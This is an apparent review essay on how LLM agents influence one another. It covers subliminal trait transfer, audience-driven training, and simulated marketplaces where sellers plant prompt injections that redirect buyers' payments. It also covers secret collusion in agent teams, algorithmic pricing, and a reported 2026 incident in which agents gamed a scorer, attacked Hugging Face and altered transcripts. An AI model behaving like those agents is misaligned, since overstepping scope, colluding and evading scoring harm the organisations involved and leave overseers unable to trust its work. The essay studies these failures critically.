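Chassang doesn't report a version of the experiment that gave vacant farms to survivors at random, which would show how much of the decline comes from rewriting alone. The differences between constitutions suggest that selection mattered, since refusing to trade slows the growth of selfish farms. But an enforcer's constitution also mentions returning beer to humans in two principles instead of one, and that repetition might preserve the idea when one of those principles disappears.

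The main pattern holds with other models. In ten runs per constitution with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the alignment shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%, in the same order as the table. In single runs with GPT-5-mini, altruists also came last and pragmatic enforcers first. The order of the two middle constitutions depended on how the software chose which principle to overwrite.

### Training for an audience's approval

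El and Zou changed the weights of two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they used to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and GPT-4o-mini provided feedback by playing all 20 members of a simulated audience that chose between them.

One training method used only the winning texts. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. A different model, GPT-4o, then checked new texts for problems. With text feedback, the rates changed as follows:

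| Problem that the checker looked for | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

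The largest percentage increase that El and Zou highlight is a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. This is a substantial change, about 32 more posts in a test set of 1,024. The 14% rise in Llama's misrepresentation is only about three more pitches. It is also smaller than the variation between three checks of the untrained model, which flagged between 1.8% and 2.5% of pitches. Llama's posts became more accurate after training.

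Success and dishonesty didn't always rise together. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often after training, but they won barely more than half of their contests against the untrained model's pitches. Some of the change may come from further training in general rather than from the audience's preferences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this possibility, reporting that even training data with no intended preference can shift a model's preferences. El and Zou compared their trained models with the originals, but training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would have shown how much the audience's choices contributed.

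The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, misrepresentation rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Three of the four trained models put less disinformation in posts than their originals did.

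Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which might reduce the problem. But if the buyer is an LLM, a simulated customer closely resembles the real one, and a seller could train its agent to exploit the specific weaknesses of the buyers it will meet.

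### Traits hidden in training data

A model can acquire a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated when it occurs. Their procedure was:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
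3. Train a "student", another copy of the original model, on 10,000 of these answers.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The rate was only 12.9% when the experimenters removed the system prompt (standing instructions) that had accompanied the training examples. It reached 97.9% when they used a different system prompt in both training and testing.

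Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The transfer was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of the method.

The effect could still be harmful, because many commercial services use LoRA to customise models. Cloud and colleagues also found strong, consistent effects in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains them.

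Other recent experiments suggest that the effect is common but uneven. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new tasks tested. In a summarising task, a preference for whales passed to the student almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

Checking the content of training data doesn't reliably prevent the transfer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models became 19 percentage points more likely to prefer dolphins after training on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model that preferred them. The increase was 18 points even when the paraphrased text contradicted that preference. A shop that trained a new selling agent on an old agent's transcripts could therefore pass on habits that nobody would find by reading the transcripts.

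Most evidence of transfer comes from pairs built on the same model. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies how traits pass through successive generations of models, cites a case in which ordinary language carried a trait between different architectures. The paper suggests that most of Cloud and colleagues' attempts at transfer between architectures failed partly because they used numbers.

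These experiments isolate the effect of changed weights well, especially with a suitable control. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) trains a second student in the same way on output from a model without the animal instruction, so any difference between the two students comes from the teacher's trait rather than from training itself.

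### Model collapse and human data

Earlier work on models that learn from other models focused on what they lose. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations became increasingly distorted.

Sampling explains the first losses. If a kind of answer has probability *p*, the chance that it is missing from *N* independent samples is (1 − *p*)^*N*. An answer that appears once in 1,000 samples on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 1,000 examples. If it is absent, the next model has no example to learn it from.

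Shumailov and colleagues found much less damage when they preserved 10% of the original human data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it. In their mathematical model, the error then stayed below a fixed limit, whereas it grew with every generation when new output replaced the old data. The language models they trained this way also avoided collapse. Keeping the original data may preserve general accuracy without removing a particular trait inherited from a teacher model, because the teacher's output is still in the training set.

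### Groups that learn only from one another

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the sampling argument to safety. If a group trains on its own output, a rare but important safe response may be missing from the data, and further training then does nothing to preserve it. They also prove that an isolated group can't gain information about human standards from one round to the next. They conclude that no group of agents can keep improving itself, remain isolated and stay safe all at once.

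The mathematics doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it allows the information to remain constant. For safety to decline, some safe responses must already be rare, and responses missing from the data must then become rarer still, which Wang and colleagues assume. Their measure also treats a loss of variety as a loss of safety, so a model that always refused dangerous requests in the same words could score worse than one that refused in many different ways.

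Wang and colleagues compared two closed systems over 20 rounds, both using Qwen3-8B. In one, a questioner set problems for a solver, and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) updated the weights of both. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers tested the agents on 50 harmful requests, using a method designed to defeat safeguards, and on 817 questions that test truthfulness.

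When training changed the weights, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. In the memory system, harmfulness rose more slowly but truthfulness fell faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared summaries repeated and reinforced mistakes.

The model's safeguards were already failing badly at the start and then got worse, so the experiment doesn't show a safe model becoming dangerous. Wang and colleagues also report no comparison with a group that received outside data, which they would need to show that isolation caused the decline. Ordinary training could also be the cause, and they cite work by Qi and co-workers showing that further training can compromise a model's safety even when its users don't intend this. The two systems also gave agents different tasks and ways of interacting, so comparing them doesn't cleanly separate the effect of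 changed weights from that of memory.

### Simulated figures in *Agent Drift*

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports much larger effects. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, and people have to intervene about three times as often. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from measurements of running agents. Rath used modelled "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and Claude, and the simulation's settings determined which results counted as correct.

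The paper's discussion of its limitations is misleading on this point, because it refers to data from financial-services applications and observation periods of up to 18 months. According to the methods section, those months are simulated time. The reported 81.5% reduction in drift from combining three countermeasures is also a simulation result. Statistical significance in these comparisons shows only that the simulation produced consistent differences.

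Some of the results are also partly circular. Rath identifies drifting systems with a stability index that combines 12 measures, including how often people intervene and how often agents agree, and then finds that systems with low scores need more intervention and have more conflicts. The index may still be useful as a list of things to record in a real system, such as changes in which tools an agent uses or how many messages it needs to hand over a task.

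### Which design isolates which cause

| Experiment | Weights change | Context accumulates | Selection acts on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Chassang | No | Yes | Yes |
| El and Zou | Yes | No | No |
| Nief and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, trained pair | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, agents with memory | No | Yes | No |

El and Zou's method selects texts rather than agents. The audience picks a pitch, and training then builds the pitch's features into the model's weights.

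No experiment in the table isolates selection among agents. Chassang's farming game could do so if it started with a mixture of altruistic and selfish farms, allowed no rewriting of their constitutions, and kept the model fixed. Comparing runs in which investment wins new farms with runs that assign them at random would then measure the effect of selection alone.

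## Simulated marketplaces and shared tasks

In the pricing experiments, a formula simulated the buyers, and the sellers' agents could do little except set prices. In a simulated marketplace, agents act for both buyers and sellers. A buyer's agent has to search for sellers, question them in ordinary language and choose among their offers. The researchers decide what every customer wants and what every seller stocks, so they know the best deal available and can measure how far short of it an agent falls. Other researchers similarly compare the score of a team of agents on a shared task with the best score the team could have achieved.

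### How the market works

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a market that Microsoft built with 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or home contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase takes four steps:

1. The customer's agent searches and receives a list of business names and descriptions.
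2. It writes to some of the businesses to ask about prices and extras.
3. A business's agent replies and can send a proposal that lists items and prices.
4. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it.

The customer's benefit from a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, so a customer who pays $18 gains $22. A customer who pays $18 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating loses $18. Welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers. It is highest when each customer buys from the cheapest business that meets every requirement.

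With ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. Some models, including GPT-4.1, came close to the maximum when the software gave them the three best matches. Agents can therefore get useful information from one another if the search works well.

### More options, worse purchases

When the search returned 100 results instead of three, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The number of businesses in the market stayed the same, so this tests the effect of a longer list of results, not of a growing market.

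Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than 100, yet its customers' welfare fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, according to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list brings in more early offers from unsuitable businesses, and that agents tend to accept early offers. They didn't test this explanation separately from the difficulty of handling a lot of text.

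### Taking the first offer

A separate test recorded which of three proposals each agent accepted. The blog post gives these shares:

| Customer's agent | First received | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave an advantage of 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times (60% against 13.3%) in their mildest case, when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 purchases. Fifteen purchases are enough to show a strong preference for the first offer, but too few to rank the models.

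If the household's agent bought a dishwasher this way, it would buy from the shop whose software responded fastest, even though the household had asked for a quiet machine at a good price.

The test doesn't show how much customers lose from this. Bansal and colleagues used identical businesses when they tested the effect of order in search results. If they did the same here, waiting for another offer would have gained the customer nothing. They also warn that businesses may compete on speed instead of quality, but their simulated businesses don't learn from past sales, so this is a prediction.

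### Newer models

There doesn't appear to be a published rerun of this market with 2026 models, but there are related tests. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models a choice of hotels, with all the options on screen at once. Five small or older models took the first one listed at least 88% of the time. Among the other 23, the highest rate was about 81%, and the more capable models, such as GPT-5.4, chose consistently on price and quality. Capable models can therefore compare offers that are in front of them, but this test doesn't show whether they would wait for offers that haven't arrived. In another setting, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a strong bias towards early options among AI shoppers.

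Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests bargaining between one buyer and one seller. It scores the buyer's agent from 0, when the price is the most the buyer would pay, to 1, when it is the least the seller would take. If those limits are $100 and $60, a price of $98 scores 0.05. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but all four models tested scored close to zero, which means the buyer paid close to their limit. GPT-4.1 made little effort to bargain in 95% of tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained properly but got a poor price in about 90% of tasks.

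Gemini 3 Flash also played the seller in every test, so essentially the same model captured nearly all the value in one role and almost none in the other. This suggests that role matters more than skill, possibly because the seller always made the first offer. In the trading experiments in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced even traders on the opposite side, who had no need to match or beat it.

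### Which manipulation worked

Bansal and colleagues also had businesses plant false or hostile text in their descriptions.

| Text in the description | Models it worked on |
|---|---|
| Invented awards and certificates | GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B |
| Invented reviews and popularity claims | GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B |
| Fake instructions to choose this business (prompt injection) | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B |
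| Fake emergency orders to avoid all competitors | The same three, and partly Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Prompt injection often sent every payment to the attacker. An agent that pays because of instructions in a shop's description is obeying someone who isn't its principal. A fifth tactic, scaring customers with claims of food poisoning at rival restaurants, had no effect on the more resistant models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every tactic. The paper also lists GPT-4.1 among the resistant models, but a caption in the blog post contradicts this, describing it as much more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

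### Descriptions that stop being informative

Sellers' agents can mislead buyers without anyone planning an attack. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from real software tools that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram. They first ran every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer each of 360 questions. Sellers' agents then rewrote their tools' descriptions over 19 rounds, instructed only to get selected more often. The buyers' agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the descriptions.

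With all five models, sellers claimed more and more features, including some their tools rarely delivered. Buyers still chose well with four of the models, but with the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied the most successful descriptions until the tools sounded alike. Buyers then took the first tool on the list for 61–79% of questions, although the order was randomized. On Amazon, their success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% they would get by choosing at random.

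So even strong models fall back on list order when a machine signal no longer carries information. The sellers did what their principals asked, and the buyers' principals bore the harm. But the buyers had no ratings, seller names or prices to go by. A real store would give them more information, though programs may write some of that too.

### Sales that complete but go wrong

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran second-hand markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. They then let each of five models control 20 of the agents for another week. The agents had instructions to list only what they owned and describe it truthfully.

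All five models promised the same item to more than one buyer. When the researchers added deadlines and sales targets, attempts to do this rose from 71 to 107. Deals also rose, from 1,457 to 1,921, so part of the increase came from more trading. The platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, which makes this mistake easier than it would be in a shop with automatic stock control.

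Under the ordinary instructions, 27% of deals counted as completed even though a tested agent had done something unsafe, such as sharing private details or confirming a purchase before delivery. An owner who checked only whether the sale went through would have missed these unsafe actions.

### Collusion inside a team

A few agents in the same organisation can favour one another at the team's expense, even though they have no market to rig. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this by regret in tasks with a known scoring formula: sharing out software jobs, scheduling hospital patients and arranging meetings.

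Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, each pick one of five jobs. A and B secretly agree to take the two jobs that suit C and D best, and falsely tell C and D that the spare fifth job has been taken.

| Agent | Score in the team's best plan | Score after the secret deal | Best score from changing only its own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| B | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| C | 30 | 16 | 22 |
| D | 30 | 16 | 18 |
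| Total | 100 | 85 | |

The team's overall regret is 100 − 85 = 15. Nakamura and colleagues also calculate a "coalition advantage" to show who bears the loss. C could have scored 6 more and D 2 more by switching to the spare job, so their average regret is 4. A and B couldn't have done better by switching, so their regret is 0 and their advantage is 4 − 0 = 4. The team's principal wanted the highest total, but A and B put each other's scores first.

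In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude, and compared each team with the same team without the channel. They used coalition advantage to measure what the pair did, and had GPT-5.4 rate what the agents wrote from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

With private channels, the pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but about half would show some rise by chance alone. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channels may have had no effect on the advantage. They had a clearer effect on what the agents wrote, as the rating of the messages rose reliably by about half a point.

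Even the messages can be read more charitably. In one that the paper reproduces, an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a good colleague would. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. They found a significant gain in advantage for GPT-4.1-mini over 50 repeats, but they had picked that model because its first result was high.

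When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint score, the pair's advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. Some agents still colluded only "on paper": they planned to help each other but then chose jobs that didn't. Pairs running on Kimi K2 gained little even when they chose first and better jobs were available. An auditor who read only the messages would overestimate the harm in such cases.

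Someone who watches only the team's total score can also miss collusion that succeeds. In the hospital task, one agent controlled the supplies that every department needed. Groups that included this agent usually gained an advantage when told to favour themselves, but the hospital's overall score stayed about the same as without collusion.

### Assigned preferences and imaginary money

The simulated customers have only the preferences that researchers gave them. In Microsoft's market, a customer loses nothing by waiting and gets no value from a meal that lacks even one requested extra. A hungry person might reasonably take the first acceptable offer, or go without outdoor seating to save $5. An agent's score under the formula therefore may not reflect how well it would serve that person.

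No one loses real money either, so no customer complains, demands a refund or switches to another agent. Such reactions might correct some of these failures, but only the ones people notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a small trial in which Claude models traded volunteers' real belongings, people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't realise it.

The studies also cover a narrow range of models. The evidence on first offers comes from models released by 2025. In the tool markets, all ten sellers used the same model at any one time, and most of the Colosseum teams shared a single model. Sellers using different models might not have copied one another so closely that their descriptions became indistinguishable, and a team of different models might find it harder or easier to keep a secret agreement.

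## Records of deployed systems

Records of actual markets avoid the main weakness of simulated ones, because real shops and traders lose money when their programs go wrong. But nobody set these markets up as tests, so the competitive price is usually unknown, researchers cannot rerun events with one program removed, and they sometimes have to work out which firms use a program. The longest records also come from markets run by simpler algorithms, so they apply to LLM agents only by analogy.

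### Petrol stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to apps and car navigation systems. The rule was meant to help drivers find cheap fuel, after regulators became concerned about tacit collusion. It also lets a station's pricing software track almost every price change its rivals make.

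Software that learns from such data became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price records to estimate what it did to stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. No public list shows which stations bought the software, so they had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in an article with the same title. They looked for sudden changes in four habits:

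- how often a station changed its price each day
- how quickly it responded to a rival's price change
- how strongly its price reacted to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price reacted to local weather

For each habit, the researchers found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, as one would expect if the software caused them.

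Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology, but that decision shouldn't depend on the skill of any one station's manager. With this correction, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

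The average hides a large difference between local markets. A draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), gives the details:

| Stations in the postcode area | Which of them adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | About 38%, or 3.2 cents per litre |

Where both stations adopted, prices rose by 4 cents per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. The final version of the study found that margins in three-station markets also rose only if all three stations adopted.

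In the draft, margins at stations without local rivals hardly moved, and their highest prices fell. Software could raise margins simply by predicting demand better, but if that were the main cause, these stations should have gained too.

Stations also behaved differently once both had adopted. When one cut its price, the other was more likely than before to cut its own immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. The more expensive station was also less likely to undercut the cheaper one. This behavior is consistent with the threat of a price war discouraging price cuts.

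### What else could explain the petrol margins

In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues interpret this as the programs slowly learning to collude, but a year seems too short for them to have learned only from their own profits. Even at ten price changes a day, a year contains only 3,650 rounds, while the programs that Bichler and colleagues simulated needed at least 100,000 to settle when they learned that way. The petrol programs would have had to learn faster, perhaps from old records or from many stations at once. Clark and Ershov write that such software trains on historical data before it sets any prices.

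Two rival stations may also have used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted a program from a single supplier, a2i Systems. If both stations in a town ran it, prices could have risen because one company designed both pricing rules, without either program learning anything about the other. This would resemble the shared adviser in Cao and Hu's model, and what plaintiffs allege about RealPage's rent-setting software in the United States, more than two independent programs in a price war. The data don't show which software each station used. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to conduct a census, because shared software and independent programs call for different responses.

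The correction for differences between stations also has a weakness. If a brand's headquarters promoted the software and changed its pricing strategy at the same time, the estimate of the software's effect would include the effect of the new strategy.

Some of the estimates changed between versions of the study. The draft used three habits instead of four, counted 30% of stations as adopters instead of 20%, and put the average effect at 9% instead of 15%. The estimated effect of full local adoption stayed close to 40% throughout, so it is probably more reliable. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company in the study.

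The pattern agrees with the results from the laboratory markets of Keppo and colleagues, where mismatched sellers charged less than matched ones. The study measures how margins changed after people handed pricing to software. People may already have been keeping those margins high, so the pattern doesn't show that prices are competitive when only one station adopts the software.

### Job adverts and markups

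*The rise of AI pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect across the United States economy. It used online job adverts from 2010 to early 2024 and treated a firm as using AI pricing if it advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing". Such jobs made up a tiny share of all pricing jobs in 2010. By 2024 the share had risen more than tenfold, after peaking at 1.5% in 2021.

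They then compared the adverts with listed companies' accounts from 2010 to 2023. For each percentage point increase in AI jobs' share of a firm's pricing jobs, its markup (the ratio of sales to the cost of goods sold) grew by an extra 0.26% over the whole period. For a product that costs €100 to make and sells for €150, that adds about 39 cents to the price. The estimate is statistically significant only when the comparison controls for firm features such as size and productivity.

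The job adverts are an imperfect guide to which firms use AI pricing. Uber began to automate its surge pricing around 2012, but first advertised AI pricing jobs in 2013, because engineers outside the pricing team did the earlier work. A firm that buys ready-made software, as many petrol stations did, may never advertise such a job.

The Kansas City Fed describes the financial changes as following a firm's adoption of AI pricing, but a comparison of growth over the same 13 years can't establish which came first. Firms that were already larger and more productive were more likely to adopt AI pricing.

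A causal link would not necessarily mean collusion either. Adams and colleagues explain their results with a model of a single firm that has no competitors and charges more because it uses AI to learn what different customers will pay. The petrol study could test this kind of explanation by looking at stations without rivals, but company accounts don't allow that comparison.

Highfill and Samuels find in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that US industries that use AI more intensively charge lower prices, partly because their costs are lower. They measure all kinds of AI use, so both results can be right. If AI cuts the cost of a product from €80 to €70 and its price falls from €100 to €95, buyers pay less even though the markup has risen from 1.25 to 1.36.

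### The Flash Crash of 2010

Trading programs offer the best-documented case of a fast feedback loop. On 6 May 2010, thousands of American securities lost as much as 15% of their value within minutes and then recovered. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (September 2010), written jointly by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, is the official account.

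The regulators traced the crash to one large trader who wanted to protect an existing investment against falling prices. The trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order.

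High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and began reselling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, these programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect.

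The selling program responded only to volume, which other programs could raise without bringing in new buyers. Suppose each contract it sold changed hands *k* times within the next minute, counting the original sale. Each sale would then add *k* contracts to the volume, and the program would respond by selling 0.09*k* more. If *k* were above about 11, each sale would lead to more than one further sale, but even a smaller *k* would speed up the order. The quoted figures don't show whether *k* exceeded this threshold.

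The same trader had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. That time, people entered some orders by hand, and the programs took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. This suggests the instruction mattered a great deal, but the market was already under stress on the day of the crash, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

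Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the trading industry doubted the official explanation. Its headline suggested that the hot potato "may be a red herring". Trade records can prove that programs passed contracts in circles, but not that prices would have held up otherwise. The loop was over before most of the programs' owners could have stepped in, whereas the looping book prices of 2011 took weeks to peak.

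### Agents that found one another

There is no comparable record of prices set by LLM agents, but there is one detailed record of LLM agents changing one another's aims. It comes from the July 2026 security test in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

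OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete that way, which they hadn't intended. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages where other agents would find them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

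Conventions spread on the message board much as they did in the naming game of Ashery and colleagues. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. Another independently had the same idea about five hours later, a few others adopted it, and agents then began explicitly copying it. Agents also had trouble telling who had written a message. After one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

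### A mistaken belief passed on as fact

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without completing the tasks. They were reluctant to rely on this method because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to believe that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

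About ten hours after the board began, its founder handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The notes and messages described the scorer as strict and did not mark this as a guess. The newcomer then organised hundreds of agents to look for ways round the supposed check. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from the newcomer, directly or through other agents.

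The group did correct some of its errors. One agent predicted, on little evidence, when the agents' computing environments would next reset, and others soon showed that it was wrong because they could all observe the resets. The belief about scoring was much harder to test, because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer and couldn't tell the others its score. These agents also had no people on the message board to correct them, unlike the AI Village agents that kept looking for an invented contact list.

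### Why agents joined, and why a few refused

The agents moved to the attack very quickly. About 20% of those on the board were taking part before one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and more than 90% joined in the period that followed. Wijk and colleagues used AI analysts to label the reasons written down by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

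| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain resources that the group could share | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

So most of the agents were pursuing a high score, and the false belief gave them reason to think the attack would help. Fewer than half wrote that they joined because of an assignment or to help others. But an agent may be influenced by its peers without listing them as a reason. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

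Some agents put the group's interests above their own task. One promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its task, then tried to postpone the experiment. It gave in when another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds of others. But the agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment later called off its own because it decided the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

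Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task or questioned its ethics, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another wouldn't shut down or alter Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

Agents also used the board to restrain one another. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent appears to have found the credentials used to begin the attack, so it seems to have objected to deceiving a person but not to breaking into a company's systems. Other requests for approval were little more than a formality. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

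No agent is known to have told a human about the attack. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases of an agent considering it. Those agents decided that reporting wasn't their job, saw no way to do it, or raised the matter on the message board instead. The attack faded when a large group of agents stopped running at once, probably because something outside the group had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

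### How far the transcripts can be trusted

Refusals had less effect on the message board than in Chassang's farming game, because an agent that refused to join deprived the others only of its own help. Chassang suggests that visible successes persuaded agents to adopt one another's ideas. The transcripts are consistent with this, but the agents could also have reached the same conclusions independently once an opportunity appeared, since nearly all of them ran on the same model and many had impossible tasks. Replaying the agents with and without the messages that urged them to join would help distinguish between these explanations.

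One OpenAI researcher said the company had also trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations. That could explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this possibility.

The 90% figure applies to agents that had already found the board, often while looking for ways to cheat. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The safeguards that normally block hacking requests were switched off for the test, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol.

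The record has gaps. Agents altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases that the investigators noticed were small trials. The investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, but the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note otherwise.

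Even a complete transcript would contain only the reasons the agents wrote down. Fish and colleagues tested such reasons by editing them and rerunning the agent. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because they had no access to the research model that carried out most of the attack.

### Agents that traded for real people

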